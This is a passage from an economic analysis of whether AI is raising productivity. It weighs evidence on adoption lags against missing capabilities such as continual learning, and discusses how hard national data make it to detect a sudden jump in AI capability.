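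Some economists did find a link between AI and industry productivity. Keynes describes a St. Louis Fed post that used workers' own estimates of how much time AI saved them. The post compared each industry's productivity growth between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025 with its growth in 2015–19. Growth had sped up the most in industries where workers reported saving the most time, such as information services and professional and technical services. The link became slightly stronger when data from the third quarter of 2025 were added.

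This result doesn't necessarily contradict Luck's. Time savings reflect how intensively workers use AI, while many exposure measures only estimate which jobs AI could affect. The St. Louis figures also include part of 2025. But workers may misjudge how much time they save, and they don't always use that time to produce more. Subtracting an industry's old growth rate removes long-standing differences between industries but not new ones, such as those caused by firms letting go of workers they hoarded during the pandemic. A booming industry may also have more money to spend on AI.

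The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Since 2010, growth has averaged 7.68 per cent in the sector and 1.22 per cent in the whole economy.

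The sector employs 1.8 per cent of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each produces about four times as much as the average American worker. That makes the sector roughly 7 per cent of the economy. Its growth was about 6 points faster than usual, which would have added around 0.4 points to national productivity growth. National growth was about 0.95 points above its average that year, so the sector could account for nearly half of the difference.

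The St. Louis Fed says only that AI-driven gains seem possible. Some of the increase may come from selling AI rather than using it, because the sector includes the data centres that run AI systems. The late-1990s boom had a similar split between making computers and using them. Technology companies also overhired during the pandemic. Stephen Brown, an economist at Capital Economics whom Ma quotes, replies that job cuts have continued even as the industry's output has boomed, and he sees a large contribution from AI. One year of fast growth in a sector that always grows fast cannot settle the argument, but it is an early sign one would expect if AI were starting to produce gains where people use it most.

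### Could the gains stay small for good?

The explanations so far assume that AI will bring large gains, but that these have been slow to arrive or hard to see. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT, doubts that the gains will be large. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes him as saying that, given what current AI systems are meant to do, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American TFP by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

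Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reach a figure about ten times as high in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. They use the same basic formula as Acemoglu:

TFP gain over ten years = e × p × s × ℓ.

Here e is the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, and p is the fraction of that work where using AI will be profitable within ten years. For those tasks, s is the saving in labour costs and ℓ is labour's share of the total cost. The next table shows Acemoglu's inputs, slightly rounded, beside a set of inputs that reproduces Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

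| Input | Acemoglu | Inputs that give Aghion and Bunel's central figure | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| p: part of it where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| s: saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| ℓ: labour's share of cost | 54% | 57% | 1.1 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

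Most of the gap comes from a combination of how much work AI could affect and how much of that work will be worth automating. The saving on each task, which most experiments measure, matters less.

Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for p looks especially low. It comes from research on computer vision, which estimated the share of the work such systems could do that would be worth automating at the prices of the time. Chatbots cost much less to set up than a camera system built for one factory, and AI prices have been falling quickly, so Aghion and Bunel have good reason to expect p to rise over ten years.

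Their case for a higher s is weaker. Acemoglu's 27 per cent is the average of the gains in two experiments, 14 per cent in customer support and 40 per cent in writing. Choosing 40 per cent means assuming that the larger gain is typical. The software studies discussed earlier suggest caution, because large gains in writing code led to much smaller gains in released software.

Other estimates cited by Yotzov and colleagues vary just as widely. Briggs and Kodnani (2023) forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. Misch and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's approach to Europe and estimated a TFP gain of about 1.1 per cent over five years.

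It is hard to tell from recent productivity figures which of these forecasts is right. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year, a tenth of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' recent revision to one quarter's growth rate. An extra 0.68 points a year would be easier to see, but only over several years and if other causes of growth stayed fairly steady. The executives' forecasts are more optimistic than Acemoglu's. American executives expect a 2.3 per cent gain in three years, but that figure is for sales per employee, which can rise without any increase in TFP.

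A missing-piece forecast and Acemoglu's estimate can both be right, because his inputs roughly describe AI's capabilities and costs in 2023. If someone added the missing piece, AI could affect more work (raising e), more of that work would be worth automating (raising p), and each task might become cheaper (raising s). As the table shows, tripling e, doubling p and raising s by half would multiply the predicted gain by about nine, even though none of those changes is extreme alone.

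The formula works less well for large improvements in AI than for small ones, because a task that becomes very cheap also becomes a smaller share of total costs, and the tasks that AI cannot do then limit further gains. It also leaves out new products and faster research. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research and development, which could raise productivity later in ways that adding up today's tasks would miss.

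### Which readings do these results exclude?

The executives' answers rule out AI having already transformed the typical firm by January 2026, because an executive who might miss a 1 per cent gain would notice a 20 per cent one. They do not rule out very large gains at a few firms, where a capability jump would probably appear first.

Luck's comparison of industries makes it unlikely that AI had strongly raised productivity across whole industries by 2024. It does not rule out a later effect, and the information sector's recent growth is a reason to keep looking for one. That growth is also evidence against the claim that productivity is weak everywhere people use AI heavily.

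Even with a generous allowance for unrecorded work, the adjusted TFP figures make it hard to argue that official statistics are missing a national boom because of the J-curve. American productivity is not stagnant, either. Official figures show it growing faster than before the pandemic, but the timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration.

The factory study shows that adopting AI doesn't always bring immediate gains, at least for the older kinds of AI it covers. It also shows that a dip in productivity can be a real loss.

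The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel are forecasts, so they do not rule out any account of the present. They do show that someone can expect small gains just by believing that AI will profitably do only a small share of the economy's work, without also believing that firms are slow or that statisticians are missing much.

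## Is AI's limited effect due to slow organisations or to missing capabilities?

AI has spread widely, but most firms use it lightly. One explanation is that firms and regulators take years to change how they work, even when a technology is ready. Another is that AI cannot yet do much of what employers need. If slow organisations are the obstacle, they will also be slow to make use of any new capability. If the obstacle is a missing capability, AI could become much more useful soon after developers add it.

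### Wide adoption, light use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Its original question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes to the new question had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Much of the near-doubling between the two series, around the end of 2025, comes from the new wording.

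Both series are far below the 78 per cent found for American firms in the executive survey described earlier. This is probably mostly because the Census figure counts a two-person shop as much as a bank, and most American businesses have only a few employees.

Individuals took up AI faster than firms did. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. But a weekly user may ask only one question a week, so it helps to separate adoption from intensity of use:

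share of working time that involves AI = share of workers who use it × share of their time in which they use it.

If 40 per cent of workers use AI for 5 per cent of their hours, AI is involved in 2 per cent of working time. Its use could grow several times over even if no more workers adopted it.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, measured intensity of use from the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. They counted output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total rose sevenfold, while the total for firms that already had the product in June 2025 rose about fourfold. If the June 2025 total is 1, existing customers grew from 1 to about 4 and newer customers added about 3, so existing customers accounted for about half of the increase.

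Tokens are an imperfect measure of work, because the count also rises if a model gives longer answers to the same questions or if employees switch from personal accounts to their employer's. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Still, a fourfold rise among existing customers in nine months is strong evidence that organisations kept expanding their use of AI after buying it.

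Six months after their firm adopted the product, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The heaviest users are therefore often people with little power to reorganise the firm. Executives who answer surveys about AI may also see less of its use than their junior colleagues do.

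Large firms were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at other firms. Companies that had spent more per employee on sales and administration in the years up to 2021 were also more likely to adopt it, which fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment. But the link was no longer statistically clear when technology and research-heavy industries were excluded.

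### The case that institutions set the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. Faster progress in methods doesn't automatically speed up the other two, because people and institutions can change only so fast. They cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

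Their case is most convincing where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests. When independent researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. It is sensible for a hospital to insist on long trials after that. A new system that was reliable would need the same trials, because nobody could be sure of its reliability beforehand. So even a large capability jump would take time to reach patients.

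The sepsis tool failed because it made bad predictions, so it is also an example of missing capability. Much office work carries little risk. A firm can throw away a bad AI draft of its marketing copy, for example, so safety trials can't explain light use of AI there. For that kind of work, the argument that organisations are slow has to depend on habits, management and the other changes a new technology needs before it raises productivity.

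A 2023 survey of AI researchers seems to support a long delay between capability and use. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare these forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, and explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

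The 69-year gap is poor evidence about diffusion because, for both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. One question was about tasks and the other about whole occupations. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, so the gap probably shows how much the answers depend on wording.

### The case that models cannot learn on the job

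Dwarkesh Patel called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope". He thinks firms make little use of AI because it lacks an ability that almost every employee has. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that.

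Patel draws a different conclusion. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and many of her other small tasks are just as specific. Training a model for each would cost more than it saved. Employees are valuable because they pick up such tasks from a little feedback and experience, without a training programme.

The ability he has in mind is continual learning. A chatbot can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that it starts the next one without that knowledge unless it has saved notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia that prevents a person from forming new memories.

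Notes only partly solve the problem. In an earlier essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next one. No student would learn to play, however good the advice became. Patel had spent a long time building AI tools for his podcast and rated them 5 out of 10 on simple writing tasks. His business is tiny and he wanted the tools to work, so slow management probably doesn't explain his disappointment.

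Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models could soon learn such skills at work, he argues, this spending would be pointless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replies that the aim is to teach general skills through varied practice, just as earlier language models became more general when developers trained them on a wider range of text. A company would buy many environments under either explanation, so a better test would be whether practice with some programs makes a model good at others it has never used.

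Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. But Patel expects this ability to arrive gradually. He expects AI companies to release something they call continual learning in 2026, human-level learning to take another five to ten years, and further gaps to emerge after that. Because he expects no abrupt rise in usefulness, his view is only partly a missing-piece forecast.

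### Is continual learning really the bottleneck?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, which collects several replies to Patel's earlier essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is useful but thinks something else limits AI on most useful tasks. He argues that in programming, AI could not match a person given three hours because it was a poor agent or got confused. AI agents have improved a great deal since he wrote this in 2025, so a longer memory was evidently not the only thing that could make them more useful.

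Greenblatt also thinks current training methods could produce something like human learning. People notice whether their work went well and adjust. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but both abilities are improving gradually. If he is right, progress may not depend on finding a single missing capability.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects something closer to a jump. He thinks this kind of limitation can persist until someone finds a trick that removes it, and gives the example of training models to reason step by step. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts a 50 per cent chance on flexible learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. He expects that AI capable of doing research will speed up the search for a solution. His scenario still begins with a clumsy version,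 in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on records of its work.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts (the text a model can draw on while it works) and good memory systems could replace changes to the model itself for most practical purposes. Changing a model during use so that it learns new things can make it forget old ones.

Mowshowitz similarly argues that employers may spend years training a person, but few have invested anything comparable in adapting an AI system to a job. He thinks this is reasonable while models are improving quickly. Suppose a firm could spend $1 million fitting today's model to its work and save $600,000 a year. That is a good investment if the model will remain the best available for five years. If next year's model will do the same work without any fitting, the firm would lose $400,000 by acting now.

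Rapid progress can therefore reduce firms' use of AI even when there is nothing wrong with the firms or the models, so a pause in progress might lead firms to do more with the models they have. But Patel thinks today's systems could not transform the economy even if progress stopped completely, because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them.

### The immigrant comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, argues that AGI could join an economy immediately in the same way that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants do. His *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms and perhaps robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. He says it doesn't exist yet.

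Patel adds that such an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and use what other copies had learned there. A firm that was happy with one AI could also run another copy, avoiding the risk of hiring a stranger and finding out too late that they are bad at the job. He concludes that firms, which hire people all the time, would have little trouble hiring AGI.

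But immigrants enter jobs that employers have already designed for people. When a company hires an accountant from abroad, it already has a contract, a login, a supervisor and a rule about who signs the accounts. An AI system might write reports faster than any accountant but make errors no accountant would. The company has to decide which records the system may see, who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes. Immigrants don't always start work immediately, either. Surgeons who move to the United States have usually had to repeat years of hospital training before operating, even though they could already do the work.

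This reply holds for AI like today's, which has an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, but is less convincing for the AGI that Byrnes describes. A system that could do everything an accountant does could take the accountant's existing job, and one that could run a company could compete with firms that refused to change. Such systems would still need licences and customers' trust in fields such as surgery.

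Byrnes has a good argument that AGI would spread faster than electricity did. If AGI would spread quickly and today's AI is spreading slowly, then today's AI is not AGI, but almost nobody in this debate claims otherwise. The comparison cannot show how much more firms could do with existing models, or whether those models' main weakness is poor continual learning, unreliability or several problems at once.

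Firms may not need AI that works like a person. One respondent to Patel in Mowshowitz's collection asks whether new workflows could make good use of the work AI already does. Mowshowitz expects firms to build around what models can do instead of waiting for them to fit jobs designed for people. Building this way may take longer than hiring an immigrant, but it doesn't require AGI.

### Fast, but not instant

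Amodei takes a middle position in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks AI's capabilities are growing exponentially and that its spread through the economy is also exponential, but delayed. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

Amodei's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He says start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do, even though a developer at either can set the tool up easily. A large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its leaders have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million. They then have to explain the decision to managers and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

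This example is good evidence for an adoption lag, because the same product is available to both kinds of firm at the same time. But a delay of months is much shorter than the decades electricity took. The example also comes from someone who sells the product and has reason to blame slow sales on customers' procedures.

Amodei and Patel agree on more than their argument about diffusion suggests. Amodei denies that AI is basically at AGI, and says everyone in Washington would know if it were. He also thinks a missing capability, reliable use of a computer's screen, is holding back deployment. He recalls scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, rising from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in a year and a quarter.

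He disagrees with Patel about continual learning. He thinks broad training, together with what a model can learn from its context, may be enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. A context of a million tokens already holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks. In his experience, programmers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks experience at their company. He also thinks there is a good chance that continual learning will be solved within a year or two.

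Patel replies that programming is unusual because a program's code records most of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and most of that knowledge isn't written down. Amodei answers that programming at least shows that, when written material exists, a model can read it instead of spending months learning on the job. Both points seem right, and together they imply that continual learning matters most in jobs with poor written records, and that firms could reduce the need for it by keeping better ones.

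Amodei takes the lag seriously when planning Anthropic's spending. He thinks AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two in advance. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, he says, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) contrasts this caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars that larger companies are committing each year. Patel suggests that the caution would make more sense if Amodei expected slower progress in AI itself. But it fits either view, because Anthropic would owe the same amount for computing power whether the models or the customers arrived late.

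### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Patel's most measurable argument is that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do their jobs. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) too low because the models' capabilities were limited.

Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly since then. The table uses Amodei's figures up to the end of 2025. The last figure comes from Reuters, which cited one unnamed source in August 2026. All but the first two are clearly run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

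| Date | Anthropic's annual revenue or run rate | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $0.1 billion | |
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | 10 times in a year |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | 9–10 times in a year |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 7 times in seven months |

Anthropic's growth sped up in 2026, although Amodei had guessed in February that it would slow somewhat. It grew sevenfold in seven months, which is equivalent to 25 to 30 times in a year. He had told Patel that Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow 20 or 30 times a year instead of ten, but that enterprises needed time.

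Patel overstated the gap between AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages even at the time. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, one ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone was already earning about three times as much. By the end of July, within eight months of his essay, its run rate had reached $65 billion, or about one 460th of $30 trillion. This is still a small fraction, so AI was clearly not doing most knowledge work. But it was the revenue of a single company, and Patel had expected AI models to begin earning hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, after significant progress on continual learning.

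Revenue is also a poor measure of capability because it depends on prices. Suppose an AI system does the work of a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year, and competition between AI companies lowers the system's price to $2,000 a year. The AI company then earns one-thirtieth of the bookkeeper's wage for the whole job. If AI did all $30 trillion of knowledge work at the same fraction of wages, revenue would be only $1 trillion. Patel expects competition to remain fierce, which weakens his inference from low revenue to low capability.

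Anthropic's high revenue doesn't prove large benefits either. That revenue is a cost to its customers, who must expect something worthwhile in return, but some may be experimenting or following their competitors. At the software company discussed earlier, spending on Claude Code grew far faster than developers' output.

### Why both sides can claim the growth

A simple formula shows how the same growth can support either explanation:

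share of work that AI does = C × D,

where C is the share of work that AI can do well enough and cheaply enough, and D is the share of that work which firms have actually given it.

Suppose C is 20 per cent and D is 5 per cent, so AI does 1 per cent of all work. Its share then rises sevenfold, to 7 per cent. Firms may have raised D from 5 to 35 per cent without any improvement in the models. Or better models may have raised C from 20 to 70 per cent while D only doubled, to 10 per cent. If prices stay the same, AI companies' revenue rises sevenfold in both cases.

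People who blame slow organisations can therefore see Anthropic's growth as customers catching up with what AI could already do. Those who blame missing capabilities can reply that the models improved in early 2026, while large companies did not suddenly become good at changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that AI still does a small share of all work.

The deeper disagreement is about whether adoption depends on capability. Byrnes and Patel think a sufficiently capable AI would increase adoption by itself, because it could learn a firm's procedures and work out how to fit into them. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption also has limits that don't depend on capability, such as the time needed for safety trials. Amodei thinks better models increase adoption quickly, but that someone still has to change the security settings and persuade the managers.

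One way to test whether missing capabilities limit AI's effect is to look at organisations that have already adopted it. Anthropic's engineers have immediate access to the company's models and strong incentives to use them. Yet Amodei estimated in February that AI coding tools made overall progress only 15 to 20 per cent faster, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. Slow procurement can't explain why the gain was so modest there. The rapid rise also suggests that better models were part of the cause. But these figures are one executive's guesses, and bottlenecks in the rest of the work can keep gains small even when everyone uses AI.

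### Three predictions that differ

The two explanations imply different things about what happens to old models, new firms and new releases.

| Observation | If slow organisations are the main obstacle | If missing capabilities are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a model that doesn't change | Keeps growing for years as firms reorganise | Levels off once users have learned what it can do |
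| New firms compared with old ones | New firms gain much sooner | Both meet the same limits |
| Use after a better model comes out | Continues to rise at about its old pace | Jumps for many customers at about the same time |

There is little evidence on unchanged models because developers replace them so often. The best evidence comes from autocomplete. Its model stayed the same, and Demirer and colleagues found no later surge among its early users. This supports the missing-capability explanation, but autocomplete is a simple tool that needs little reorganisation. A firm might take years to find the best use of an agent even if the agent never changed. The fourfold growth in tokens at existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI kept improving its models during those nine months.

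Other evidence also suggests that new organisations gain sooner. Younger manufacturers avoided the productivity losses that older ones suffered after adopting earlier kinds of AI, and developers at the software company gained more when working on newer code than on older code. Amodei's account of start-ups also supports this. Chatterji and colleagues' finding that large firms use less AI per employee is weaker support, because large firms aren't necessarily old and may employ more people in jobs where a chatbot is of little use. They also cite research showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than similar firms, but a different structure doesn't prove higher productivity.

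Slow organisations therefore seem to account for part of the gap between firms, but they don't easily explain why new firms haven't used AI to overtake old ones across the economy. A start-up has no old routines to abandon, so if existing models could do most office work, start-ups with very few staff should be taking customers from established companies in many industries. These start-ups may need time to win customers' trust and obtain licences. But the longer they remain rare outside software, the more likely it is that the models lack the necessary capabilities.

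Growth in the use of ChatGPT Enterprise sped up in early 2026 at firms that had adopted it at very different times. If the cause were each firm's own learning, growth should have sped up at a similar point after each adoption, and so on different dates. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly, though they don't identify it. The release of a better model could explain the change, but so could a new feature, longer answers or publicity. Most of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

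Programmers' gains rose after the release of Opus 4.5 at about the same time, and Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in the following months. Because these three changes came so close together, better models probably caused much of the recent growth in use, although the search for jumps after model releases at the single software company found none.

None of this supports the claim that a lack of continual learning was what held AI back. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was still working on continual learning, so the surge that winter came from models that could not learn on the job in the way Patel describes. Continual learning may still make AI far more useful in jobs like video editing. But AI's usefulness was already rising quickly without it, which a forecast built around that one missing capability would not have predicted.

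## Can productivity data tell a sudden jump from a steady climb?

Productivity data can eventually show that AI has raised output a lot, but they are much worse at showing whether the capability behind the increase arrived suddenly or gradually. Firms take years to make use of an improvement, so any one year's figures combine the effects of several improvements, and a sudden advance looks much like a gradual one.

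### The same 5 per cent, spread over a decade

Suppose a new ingredient arrives in year 0 and will eventually raise output by 5 per cent. Its gains come slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms remain to benefit. Economists often describe this pattern with a logistic curve, where the share of the gain that has arrived after t years is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 6))).

The 6 means that half the gain arrives within six years, and the 0.5 sets how quickly the gain arrives. About 5 per cent comes immediately, 27 per cent within four years and 88 per cent within ten. This is fast compared with steam or electricity.

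If AI improves several times, each improvement spreads along its own curve, and AI's total contribution to output in year t is

Σ (improvement in year s) × S(t − s).

Growth in any one year is therefore a blend of improvements from the previous decade or so.

Suppose capability instead climbed evenly from year −2 to year 2 and ended at the same level. The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to annual growth in each case.

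| Years after year 0 | Sudden jump | Four-year climb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.01 |

The largest gap in the table is 0.05 points. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that the standard deviation of annual US productivity growth is about as large as the changes in its trend in the early 1970s and mid-1990s. Those changes were roughly 1.5 points each, so the standard deviation is about 30 times the gap.

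A tester who knew everything about this example except which of the two accounts was true would still do badly. With perfect data for 14 years, starting when the climb began, choosing the account that fits better would give the right answer only about 53 times in 100. (This assumes that ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent from year to year.)

The two cases look alike because the gains take much longer to spread than the capability took to climb. If the gains spread four times as fast, with half arriving in 18 months, the jump would add 2.5 points a year at its fastest, while the climb would add only about 1.2. A very large improvement might spread that quickly, as with the earlier example of the insurer, which should switch immediately if the new system is cheap enough. National data could therefore test a forecast of a large jump with rapid adoption,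 but not a modest jump with slow adoption.

### How slowly forecasters noticed real changes

Even large, lasting changes in productivity growth have taken years to recognise. In 1970 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8 per cent a year. As Edge and colleagues document, the Council cut the estimate to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979, although the slowdown had begun early in the decade.

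Forecasters were also late to notice the acceleration that began around 1995. Between early 1995 and early 1999, the Council's estimate rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, and the average in a survey of professional forecasters rose from 1.6 to 1.7. A year later the two figures were 2.0 and 2.4.

The forecasters had a good excuse, because the data available at the time showed no acceleration. In January 1997 the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 per cent. Two years later that figure was 2.5 per cent. In late 1999 statisticians also changed how they measured output, which raised measured growth for earlier years.

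Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' changing estimates well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate).

The rule treats most of any surprise as temporary. If the true trend rises by one point and stays there, the estimate will have risen by about 0.2 points after two years and by half a point after nearly six. A weight above 0.115 would make the estimate adjust sooner, but it would also make it move too much after every good or bad year.

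In the 5 per cent example, this rule would have raised the estimate of trend growth by only about 0.23 points by the end of year 6, when AI was adding more than 0.6 points. A single jump is also harder to detect than a lasting change in trend, because it raises growth only while its gains are spreading. Forecasters might not recognise the faster growth until it was nearly over.

### Statistical tests for a change in trend

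Economists can also test formally for a break, meaning a date when the trend changed. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews methods that don't require knowing the date in advance. Such a test tries each possible date and measures how much better a trend line fits the data if it can change then. Even in random data, some date will always appear to improve the fit, so the test uses a stricter threshold than it would for one date chosen beforehand.

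Hansen applied these methods to American manufacturers of durable goods, using monthly data from 1947 to April 2001, according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reports that Hansen found a significant change in the mid-1990s, dated around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. So after several more years of data, the date of the change was still uncertain by about three years, nearly the length of the climb in the example above. Hansen found no break in the early 1970s, when most economists think the great slowdown began.

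These tests are least reliable for recent dates, which matter most here. Researchers therefore usually exclude the first and last 15 per cent of their data from the search. With American data from 1947 to 2026, this would exclude every date after about 2014, including the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

Van Norden used newer tests designed to detect recent changes and simulated how well they would work on Canadian data. The tests should detect a lasting change of 0.7 points within five years about half the time, and a change of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time. The jump in the example always adds less than 0.7 points a year.

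Apparent breaks can also disappear. Canadian data showed strong evidence of a change in early 1999 until a revision of GDP in May 2002 removed all of it. Van Norden also describes an American model by the economists Kahn and Rich, who said it would have detected the 1990s acceleration within about six quarters. But its later estimates for a single quarter varied widely. In September 2006 the model put the probability that the economy had been in a low-growth period in the first quarter of that year at well under 10 per cent. By December 2008 its estimate for the same quarter was above 95 per cent, and 15 months later it was below 60 per cent.

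### How large a signal might AI produce?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the American economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. All three start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and workers used it for about a tenth of those.

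| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The extra 0.4 points of GDP growth in the modest scenario would be lost among ordinary fluctuations. Growth of 5.4 per cent would be hard to miss, since the fastest rate during the dot-com boom was 4.7 per cent, in 1999. TFP would give a weaker signal in the faster-growth scenario. TFP growth would be only 1.3 points above its usual rate, because much of the extra output comes from a larger capital stock.

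Nearly all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that AI's effects so far would be small whether they will stay small or the extreme scenario is just beginning.

In this model, as in the earlier formula C × D, the share of tasks done with AI is the share AI can do multiplied by the share of those that people use it for. Doubling either number has the same effect on GDP, so we can't tell from GDP whether AI has improved or is being used more widely.

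None of the three scenarios contains a capability jump. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15 per cent even though both numbers follow smooth curves. A dramatic acceleration in GDP would therefore be strong evidence that AI had become very useful, but not that a recent breakthrough had caused a sudden jump in capability.

### What is it worth to see nothing?

If productivity growth hasn't changed two years after an ingredient arrives, the forecast should lose credibility, but perhaps only a little. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of seeing no change if the forecast is true, divided by the probability of seeing no change if the forecast is false. Multiplying the old odds on the forecast by this ratio gives the new odds.

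Suppose a real jump has a 10 per cent chance of producing a visible signal within two years, and random variation has a 5 per cent chance of producing one without a jump. Seeing no signal is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, times as likely with a jump as without one. If a jump had an 80 per cent chance of producing a signal, this ratio would be 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The table starts from even odds and keeps the rate of false signals at 5 per cent.

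| Chance that a real jump would show | Ratio after no signal | Probability of a jump after no signal | Probability of a jump after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 94% |

The 5 per cent example implies a chance of detection close to that 10 per cent. The jump in that example adds an average of 0.3 points a year in its first two years, while random variation in a two-year average has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would detect the jump about 9 per cent of the time. After ten years, the chance would still be only about 24 per cent.

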